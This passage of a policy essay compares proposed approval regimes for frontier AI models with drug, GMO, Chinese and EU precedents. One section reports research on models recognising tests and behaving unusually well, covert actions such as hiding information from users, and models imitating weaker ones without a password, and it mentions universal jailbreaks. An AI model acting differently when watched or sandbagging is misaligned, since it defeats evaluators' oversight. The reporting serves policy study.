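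That vagueness is tolerable in the July bill because a substantial modification only requires a new public report on the model's capabilities and risks. In an approval law, the same definition would determine whether a launch was legal. The bill's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. An approval law would need a similar exception, because otherwise a company would need permission to let testers gather the evidence for its application.

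### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA has faced the same problem with AI in medical devices, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. The manufacturer may want to retrain the software on new scans every few months, but a significant change to a device ordinarily needs a new submission. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

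The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes a plan with three parts. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. In a modification protocol, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, and what performance the new version has to reach. In an impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. For the stroke software, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner if the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of scans. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan, because it changes what the device is for.

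A frontier developer could file a similar plan with its first application. The plan might permit any filter update that blocks at least as many dangerous requests as the current filter on a test set held by the authority, provided the developer sends officials the results the same day. It might permit tools for searching the web or keeping a calendar, but not tools that control physical equipment. In the example, the May filter update could then go ahead at once, and so could later ones. The laboratory robots would still need a decision, and so would the bank version, since its whole purpose is to make the model better at finding software flaws. The plan only cuts the number of decisions from four to three, but filter updates are the most frequent kind of change, and nobody should want to delay them.

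The method probably transfers less well to changes in the weights. A stroke detector's manufacturer can measure whether it still detects strokes, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of abilities, and training that improves one of them can alter others that nobody thought to retest. A plan for fine-tuning would have to include a broad set of dangerous-capability tests, run every time, so it would shorten the wait somewhat without saving much work.

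### Who tests the model

The bills differ mainly in whether the government or private organisations would test the models. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI and other campaign groups had also asked for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. Such a requirement would close the gap that Anderljung and colleagues saw in a licence for deployment alone.

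The MONITOR Act and both versions of the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Under the July bill, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check that they followed their own published safety framework. Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The bill would therefore subject companies to continuous supervision without making them wait for a review before each release.

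The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the July bill, argues that a market of verifiers would attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. It also expects private experts to adapt more easily than a statute as models change. However, a developer that chooses its own verifier may choose a lenient one. The July bill addresses this risk fairly well by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. How well it works would depend on how often inadequate protection is discovered before it causes a disaster.

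Government testers have no client to please and can use classified information about threats, but they may be too few. One proposed framework would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that this requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every launch. In September, senators had still not agreed on who should test models, and Stan described that choice as the main fight in their negotiations. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts.

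### Who decides, and what silence means

Most of the proposals give the decision to a political appointee, who is the Commerce Secretary in the SAFE draft and in the emergency section of the July FRONTIER bill. An earlier approval bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have had the Energy Department run the evaluations and kept advanced systems off the market until they met its safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A minister or secretary can act within a day, as Howard Lutnick did with his letter to Anthropic, but that letter also led some people to suspect retaliation.

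Anthropic's proposal would have a court make the decision. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that under a draft bill the company has given to lawmakers, a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The July FRONTIER bill uses nearly the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but it has the Secretary act first and the court review the decision afterwards. For a hosted model, this order matters less if the judge can rule within hours, but if a hearing takes weeks, the model keeps running in the meantime under Anthropic's version.

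Every such law also has to decide whether a model can be released when the evidence about it is inconclusive. An approval requirement keeps the model off the market in that case, because the developer has to show that it is acceptable. If the government instead has a power to block releases, it has to show that the model is dangerous, and the release goes ahead if it can't. The July FRONTIER bill explicitly puts the burden of proof on the Secretary.

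An approval law also has to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA found a problem and objected within 60 days. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined resembles the 1938 law but is weaker, because CAISI could not block a release whatever it found, and developers could go ahead if it had not finished by the deadline. If the agency were understaffed, models it had no time to study would be released anyway.

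If a law treats silence as a refusal, no model can be released without a decision, but officials can block a product by doing nothing. As a compromise, the law could let the developer release the model to a few hundred vetted users once the deadline passes, or pause the deadline while officials wait for missing information. Pauses need their own time limit, because an agency under pressure could keep requesting documents. OpenAI's wait for an answer on GPT-5.6 was short by the standards of licensing agencies, but without a deadline in the statute, the next wait could be longer.

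### Stopping a model already in use

Approval rests on what testers knew at the time, so the law needs a way to suspend it. The July FRONTIER bill has the most detailed procedure available, though it was written for models that didn't need permission. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would last up to 45 days. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

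Each order would have to state what the company must do to get it lifted. The company could ask for an expedited hearing and then go to the federal court in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. These rules would be a considerable improvement for the developer and the public over the Fable 5 episode, when the government published neither its letter nor its legal basis.

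It is doubtful whether the bill would have allowed the government to stop Fable 5. Officials would have needed to find a present or impending risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, but the Amazon researchers had obtained several software vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic's best argument, that weaker models could do the same, does not fit the bill's wording well. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model", so information from a rival's chatbot would not qualify for that exclusion. Anthropic could still have argued that help anyone can get from another company's model is "publicly available" under a separate clause about weapons.

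The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out another export letter on the same grounds. An administration could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreign rivals.

An order to stop is useful only if the company can comply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

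Officials also need to hear about problems promptly, which depends on companies knowing what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a discouraging precedent. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition. An approval law that made suspension depend on a "critical safety incident" could also go years without a settled definition of that term.

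### How the bills compare

Only one bill in the table requires approval before release. The last column covers the Senate negotiators' draft, which had no public text when Stan wrote about it in September.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | Senate negotiators' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Auditors and licensed IVOs | Independent verifiers | Not settled |
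| Before release | Government approval | Tests against government standards | A public report on the model | No binding federal safety standards | Duty to design against catastrophic risks |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary | Yes, by temporary order for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, with a challenge in federal court |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Stronger ones survive | Overrides state AI laws |

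Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That description fits the administration's practice in June and July better than its practice since. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. His bill goes considerably further by making release depend on approval.

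Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three newer bills. It would go beyond regulating releases by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Its main weakness, in their view, is that most provisions would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

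It is less certain how easily the Secretary could block a model under the SAFE draft. Hashim and colleagues describe a power to stop any release that seems unacceptably dangerous. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Jacobs spoke of "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The broader power would come close to approval in practice, since a company would be unwise to launch while government testers in its offices still objected. The narrower power would leave most release decisions to the company.

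### China's filing system

China already runs something close to case-by-case approval for chatbots and similar services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to models that companies develop or use internally. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

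In China, the provider first tests its own model or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the model, then pass the case to the national office. If that office is satisfied, the service gets a filing number and a place on a public list. An app that only calls a model already on the list can use a simpler registration process with the local office, so China has in effect made the underlying model the main unit of review.

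A technical standard of February 2024 made the tests unusually specific. The provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breach of copyright. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. Any regulator could sensibly adopt the last requirement, because without it a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

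By the end of 2024 China's regulator had listed 302 services, 238 of them added that year, and local offices had registered another 105 applications. This is evidence that an authority can process hundreds of AI products a year. It is weak evidence of how long a careful review of a frontier model would take, because the Chinese tests mostly check what a chatbot says, and checking whether a model can hack into a power station is much harder. The published lists also leave out refused and withdrawn submissions, so outsiders cannot calculate the refusal rate.

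Chinese law calls the procedure a filing rather than a licence, but in practice companies need approval before they can offer a service to the public. The search company Baidu introduced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but kept it largely to invited users until 31 August, when it and several competitors opened their chatbots to everyone after getting official clearance.

### The European Union's powers without prior approval

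The EU's AI Act gives officials strong powers over general-purpose models but does not require developers to get approval before releasing one. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the July FRONTIER bill's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, but does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

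The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect in August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can order the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does require checks before sale for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules cover particular uses, however, and in most cases the provider carries out the check itself.

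For a hosted model, the Act differs from an approval system mostly in timing, since the Commission could have a dangerous service taken offline after a few days or weeks of use. A recall achieves much less once a developer has published the weights, and the Act does not require developers to wait for a decision before publishing them either.

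## How a regulator decides whether a model is safe enough to release

A regulator will have to approve or reject a model on incomplete evidence. Tests miss some dangers, and they delay the model's benefits. Drug regulators have worked under these conditions for most of a century. Many proposals for AI borrow from drug approval, so it matters which of its features make it work.

### Tests with a veto behind them

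*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) divides approval regulation into the power to require tests and the power to block the firm's next step because of the results. If officials can require tests but cannot refuse a product, the firm has little reason to look hard for bad news. Officials who can only refuse a product have to judge it by whatever the firm chose to measure.

Case-by-case approval changes what firms do long before any decision. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would want for itself, so the firm runs more trials and follows the regulator's methods closely. Most of the cost of approval comes from these trials. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents. Even a rich company therefore needs the regulator's good opinion for its next application, which gives it a reason not to mislead the regulator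 about the current one. Frontier developers replace their products much faster than drug companies do, so they might have a stronger incentive to be honest.

A regulator has less leverage once the product is on sale. Companies promised the FDA 85 further studies of the new drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. An AI regulator that approved a model in return for a promise of later testing could have the same problem.

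### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product, or by rejecting or delaying one that would benefit people. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected an application to sell thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. *Certified Safe* attributes 17 abnormal births in the United States to the drug, with most of the harm occurring abroad.

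Kelsey's caution kept a harmful drug off the market. If thalidomide had been safe, the same caution would have delayed a good drug, and hardly anyone would have noticed. People can usually identify the victims of a bad drug, but patients who would have done better on a delayed one seldom find out. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore lean towards delay. With AI, delay can also be dangerous, because defenders use the same models as attackers. While Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, security teams could not use it to find flaws in their own software.

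A test can be right about most models even if most of the models it fails are safe. Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are harmful. A test that catches 80% of harmful models would catch eight and miss two. If it also fails 10% of the safe models, it would fail 19 of them. Officials would then refuse 27 models, of which 19, or about 70%, would be safe.

A stricter pass mark would stop more harmful models, but also more safe ones. Only a better test reduces both errors. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for every requirement to come with a test that reliably fails harmful models and passes safe ones, although it acknowledges that the tolerable error rates depend on how much risk the regulator will accept.

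### Why models are harder to approve than drugs

The FDA can learn from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. AI models vary more because customers fine-tune them, connect them to other software or add their own filters. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a problem of both definition and evidence. If every customer runs a slightly different system, an accident with one is weaker evidence about the others. A company that deploys a modified model may also know too little about the original to test it properly.

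Drugs and AI models also differ in their risk of theft when they are not released. Hardly anybody wants to steal a drug that failed its trials, but a thief might want a model because it failed its tests.

Carpenter and Ezell give more weight to the difficulty of knowing what to test for. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage and enough patients to estimate how often it happens. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. AI regulators may face that uncertainty as well as the problem Guha and colleagues raised, that the list itself is incomplete. Supervisors ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that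 being able to imagine a model ending the world does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule available.

Even when the danger is well known, testers usually have to measure a substitute for it. They cannot run a trial to count how many extra biological attacks a model would cause, so they count how many difficult laboratory questions it answers and hope that the two are related. Drug regulators similarly approve some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. But doctors can eventually check tumour size against survival, while there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks to check test results against.

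Harm from a model can also spread beyond its users. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas a model released in a country with lax rules can help someone attack a hospital in another. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international standards would matter much more for AI than for medicines. Countries might compete by loosening their rules, but the history of drug regulation gives some reason for optimism. European regulators were once less demanding than the FDA and later moved towards its standards.

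Carpenter and Ezell still do not reject approval for AI. Several of the conditions that help the FDA could exist for frontier models too. Training is so expensive that there may be only a few developers, and it uses so much computing power that data centre operators could notice an undeclared project. The FDA's powers also grew slowly. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block new ones. Pharmacology and statistics had to improve alongside the later rules. Carpenter and Ezell suggest treating today's lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting, as experiments that could show which tests and definitions work.

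The main weakness of case-by-case approval, which its supporters concede, is that the first serious accident could be too severe to learn from. Learning gradually works for harms that start small and leave a record, but it is a poor plan for a danger whose first sign might be a catastrophe.

### A certification process for one model

*Certified Safe* expresses more confidence that regulators can adapt an existing process. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would follow each large model from planning to retirement, with a decision at the end of each of the first four phases.

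| Phase | What the developer provides | Decision or power of the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The computing power it plans to use in training | Whether the model is large enough to need certification |
| Before training | Design, data, timetable, predicted abilities, security measures | Permission to train |
| Training | Test results from unfinished versions, and a plan of experiments | Agreement on the requirements, the plan and the final version |
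| Showing compliance | Evidence that the model meets each requirement | Permission to deploy, on stated conditions |
| After deployment | Repeated tests, incident reports, access for inspectors | Power to fine the developer, or to suspend or revoke the certificate |

The most original part is that the developer must predict, before training starts, how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error. If the real results fall outside that margin, the developer must revise its estimates, and the agency can demand better security or pause the training. For example, the agency might pause training if a model matched the best existing ones only a third of the way through. Developers would have a reason to predict honestly, because a high estimate would bring expensive precautions and a low one would risk a pause.

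During training, the agency and the developer also agree on what the developer must show about the finished model. Aircraft rules set out such requirements in detail. One requires emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add extra conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. An AI regulator could do the same. If a model turned out to be able to use the internet by itself, for example, the agency might add a test of whether it follows the files that list which parts of a website automated visitors should avoid.

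The developer then runs the experiments. The agency, which has full access to the model, repeats some of them without saying in advance which ones, and builds up a private collection of tests. It keeps these secret because of the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. An AI developer could cheat by submitting one model and deploying another. Researchers have also shown that a model can imitate a weaker one unless the user supplies a password.

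*Certified Safe* grades the obstacles to its own plan, and some of the worst grades go to central parts of it. It rates three difficulties as "deep", meaning that they need much more work: writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets each one, and dealing with secret or substituted deployments. The plan also dates from a time when developers released a new generation every one or two years, which would have given officials several months between releases to prepare. With less time between models, the agency would have to reuse most of its requirements from one model to the next.

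### When a mistake can be undone

The requirements in *Certified Safe* depend partly on where a model will run. A simple calculation shows why the ability to withdraw a model should affect these requirements.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model brings benefits worth 10 a month for 24 months, after which it is obsolete. The model has a 5% chance of being harmful, in which case its harms exceed its benefits by 90 a month. Testing takes two months, never fails a safe model, and catches 80% of harmful ones, which then stay off the market and bring neither benefit nor harm.

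If the model is hosted and the developer can withdraw it after one month of harm, the expected values are:

- Release at once: 0.95 × 240 − 0.05 × 90 = 223.5
- Test first: 0.95 × 220 − 0.01 × 90 = 208.1

The 0.01 is the chance that the model is harmful and the test misses it. Testing loses 19 in expected benefits from safe models to prevent 3.6 in expected harm, so it would be better to release the model and monitor it.

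The developer cannot recall copies of open weights, so a harmful model does damage from its release until the end of the period, which is 24 months if the developer releases it at once and 22 if it tests first. In a third case, the model is hosted again, but the first month of harm is much worse, at −990.

| | Release at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, harm of 90 before withdrawal | 223.5 | 208.1 |
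| Open weights, no withdrawal | 120 | 189.2 |
| Hosted, harm of 990 before withdrawal | 178.5 | 199.1 |

Testing can therefore still be necessary even when a company controls the weights. The company can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot undo an attack that has already happened. Slow detection also favors testing. In the first case, testing becomes the better choice if the harmful model would otherwise run for more than about five months before anyone withdrew it.

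The next table shows how far each assumption could change, with the others held fixed, before testing would stop being worthwhile in the second and third cases.

| Assumption | Open weights | Hosted, harm of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is harmful (5%) | Down to 1.1% | Down to 2.5% |
| Harmful models caught (80%) | Down to 10% | Down to 38% |
| Safe models wrongly refused (none) | Up to 33% | Up to 10% |
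| Length of testing (2 months) | Up to 10 months | Up to 4 months |

On these figures, even a poor test is worth running before an irreversible release. For a hosted model, the result depends more on the test's accuracy, and a test that wrongly refused one safe model in eight would do more harm than good. The calculation assumes that each month of testing permanently loses a month of benefit. If a delayed model stayed useful for longer, the loss would be smaller. The calculation also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size, though many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid that risk.

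A developer that wants to publish its model's weights could first run the model as a hosted service. If one month of use always exposed a harmful model, hosting it first would be worth 223.5 with the milder harm, far more than publishing at once and more than publishing after two months of testing. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open while information arrives an option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the decision whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore.

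Waiting helps only if it produces information that could change the decision. A hosted trial shows how people use a model while the developer's filters are running, but not what they will do after removing its safeguards. *Certified Safe* sensibly suggests that testers should use whatever methods the planned release would allow real users to use. For open weights, this means testers should try to retrain the model to be dangerous before its release.

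### What tests before release can establish

No one knows the real equivalent of the 80% in the example. To measure it, researchers would need a large set of models that they already knew to be harmful or safe. Current tests are better at proving that a problem exists than at ruling one out. If testers get a model to write a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, they may not have found the right approach.

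Government testers have found problems in OpenAI's products and safeguards. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack that exploited them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

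OpenAI gave the British testers unusually deep access for this work. They could use versions of its models without the usual refusals, switch off particular safeguards and read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. This kind of access lets testers find out which layer of protection failed. Testers with only a customer's account would see a refusal but could not tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

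Testers can also measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past a safeguard. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. That increase would discourage many amateurs, but it is less of an obstacle to a determined group, which can easily put in seven hours and then share the jailbreak.

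Time limits what any of these methods can show. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it in 2023, while the White House framework gives officials 30 days. Running a set of test questions is quick, but people have to work out what the answers mean. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. Evaluators also have to try different supporting software, since a model can do much more with the right tools. A rushed test is therefore likely to underestimate what a model can do.

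Ready-made tests save some of this time. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with CAISI that should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A standard test makes results comparable across companies, but if its questions get into a later model's training data, that model's score no longer means much. This risk is another argument for the private tests in *Certified Safe*.

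Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Carpenter and Ezell mentioned in 2024 that training might teach models to behave well under examination and differently afterwards. In September 2025 Anthropic reported in the system card (technical report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised test scenarios as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns they associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests.

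*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports a related problem. The two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that noticing this made it less likely to take covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

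This matters most for tests of what a model will choose to do. Tests of what it can do are more reliable, because evaluators can retrain the model or give it better tools to bring out hidden skills, although it might still hold back on purpose. In the worked example, suppose that models' ability to detect tests cut the share of harmful models caught from 80% to 20%. Testing first would still be better for open weights, at 129.8 against 120. It would be worse for the hosted model with a severe first month, at 169.4 against 178.5, and officials would do better to focus on monitoring and quick withdrawal.

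### CAISI's capacity

CAISI, now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is very small for the work that several bills would give it. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. IFP puts the budget at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year by adding part of a loan from a government technology fund.

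IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, a $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought no computing power and hired no managers, so its technical staff is probably smaller unless other agencies lend it people. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

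Between April and June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least three new frontier models: Mythos, the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6. If five companies released models at the same rate, CAISI would receive about 30 a year. At 30 days per review, it would be reviewing two or three at any time and could assign about 17 of its 43 people to each. That might be enough to run existing tests competently, provided nobody had to invent new ones, study Chinese models or help write standards. If the law also required approval for fine-tuned versions, new tools and filter updates, and companies made four submissions per model, CAISI would have about ten reviews open at once, with four people on each. What the law requires approval for may therefore matter as much as the budget.

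IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. Its estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and only $13.7 million for running tests and following the field. IFP expects a good test to last for years. That seems optimistic when models improve this fast, but if IFP is even partly right, the cost per release would fall after the first few years.

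Politicians from the president's own party accept that the centre needs more resources. In January the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Obernolte has said it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration's budget request for 2027 would raise its funding from $11 million to only $28 million, according to slides from NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before Mythos came out.

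The centre has other problems that money would not solve. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in October that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress inconvenient findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre influence and funds.

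CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter of 26 June in which he asked Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop. CAISI has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. But a regulator learns how often its tests are wrong by comparing their results with what happens after release. Outside researchers cannot make that comparison unless CAISI publishes at least its general conclusions.

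## How Europe approved engineered organisms step by step

On 23 April 1990 the European Community, which later became the European Union, adopted two laws on engineered organisms. One covered the contained use of micro-organisms in laboratories and factories. The other, Directive 90/220/EEC, required anyone who wanted to release an engineered organism outdoors to get permission first. (A directive is a law that each member country must write into its national law.) A stricter law, *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), replaced Directive 90/220/EEC and is still in force.

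European law calls engineered organisms genetically modified organisms, or GMOs, and regulates their release on two principles. One is the case-by-case principle, under which officials assess each organism for its intended use and the place where it will live. For example, maize has almost no wild relatives in Europe, but oilseed rape can cross with wild turnip, so an inserted gene is more likely to spread to wild plants from oilseed rape than from maize.

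Under the step-by-step principle, "the containment of GMOs is reduced and the scale of release increased gradually". A developer may take the next step only if results from earlier steps show that it will be safe for people and the environment. Lawmakers wanted this caution because the effects of releasing living organisms may be irreversible.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | If officials do not answer |
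|---|---|---|---|
| Contained use, class 1 | Nobody, once officials know about the building | None | Work can start |
| Contained use, class 2 | National authority, if it objects | Up to 45 days in a new building | Work can start |
| Contained use, classes 3 and 4 | National authority | 45 or 90 days | Work cannot start |
| Field trial | National authority | 90 days, plus up to 30 for public consultation | Trial cannot start |
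| Sale | National authority, or the whole Union if another country objects | About 180 days without objections, 345 with them | Sale cannot start |

### Contained use

The four classes run from negligible risk in class 1 to high risk in class 4. A class 1 laboratory needs little more than good hygiene, while a class 4 laboratory needs an airlock and filtered air. The laboratory assesses the risk itself and chooses the class. If it is in doubt, it has to use the stricter barriers until it has evidence that weaker ones are enough.

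The current law, the European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), requires more paperwork for riskier work. A laboratory must notify officials before it first uses a building for engineered micro-organisms. It can then start further class 1 projects without notifying them again, provided it keeps records. Each class 2 project needs its own notification but can begin at once if the building is already cleared for such work. Only class 3 and 4 projects always need written consent.

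Few projects reach class 3 or 4. Austria received 217 new notifications for micro-organisms between June 2009 and June 2014, of which six were in class 3 and none in class 4, according to European Commission figures. Austrian officials could therefore reserve their closest scrutiny for about one project a year.

### Field trials

Part B of the 2001 directive covers experimental releases. The developer applies to the country where it wants to hold the trial. The application describes the organism, the site, the staff and how the organism might interact with its surroundings. It also includes an environmental risk assessment and plans for monitoring, waste, clean-up and emergencies.

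The national authority has 90 days to reply in writing. Days spent waiting for missing information don't count, and the authority has to explain why it needs that information. Other countries receive a summary and can comment, but they have no vote. After the trial the developer reports any risks it found, especially if it hopes to sell the organism later. If worrying information emerges before the trial ends, the authority can change the conditions or stop the trial.

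Lawmakers expected officials to need less information as they gained experience. In November 1994 the Commission introduced simplified procedures for crops that scientists understood well. A developer could use one application for several trials at different sites and over several years, even if the plants carried different inserted genes, as long as those genes were also well understood. Each country could choose whether to offer these procedures. The European Union kept them in the 2001 directive and allowed similar ones for other organisms, but developers still had to wait for written consent.

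Trial applications rose to about 250 in 1997. They then fell by roughly three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Applications recovered to around 100 a year in the late 2000s but fell to roughly a dozen a year by the late 2010s.

The rules for trials hardly changed during the first decline, so they probably did not cause it. Companies had less reason to test crops in Europe once they doubted they could ever sell them there. Protesters had also begun destroying trials. The 2001 directive later required public registers of trial locations, which informed neighbours but also made the fields easier for protesters to find.

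### Permission to sell

Under Part C of the directive, a developer that wants to sell a crop has to supply everything it learned from its trials, along with instructions for use, a label and a plan for monitoring the crop after sale. Assessors start by comparing the engineered plant with its closest conventional counterpart, as *Legislation governing genetically modified and genome‐edited crops in Europe* explains. They then investigate the differences, checking, for example, whether a new protein is toxic or could cause allergies, and whether the new gene could move into other plants.

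A single country can approve a trial, but any country can object to a sale, because consent to sell is valid throughout the Union. The developer applies in one country, whose authority has 90 days to write an assessment. The Commission has 30 days to circulate it, and the other countries then have 60 days to object. If none does, the first country gives its consent about 180 days after the application.

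If a country objects, the governments have 105 days from circulation, instead of 60, to settle the matter. If they fail, the Union has another 120 days to decide. The whole process can then take up to 345 days (90 + 30 + 105 + 120), excluding up to 90 days for scientific advice, up to three months for ministers to vote and any time the developer spends answering questions. An application can therefore take about a year and a half without anyone missing a deadline.

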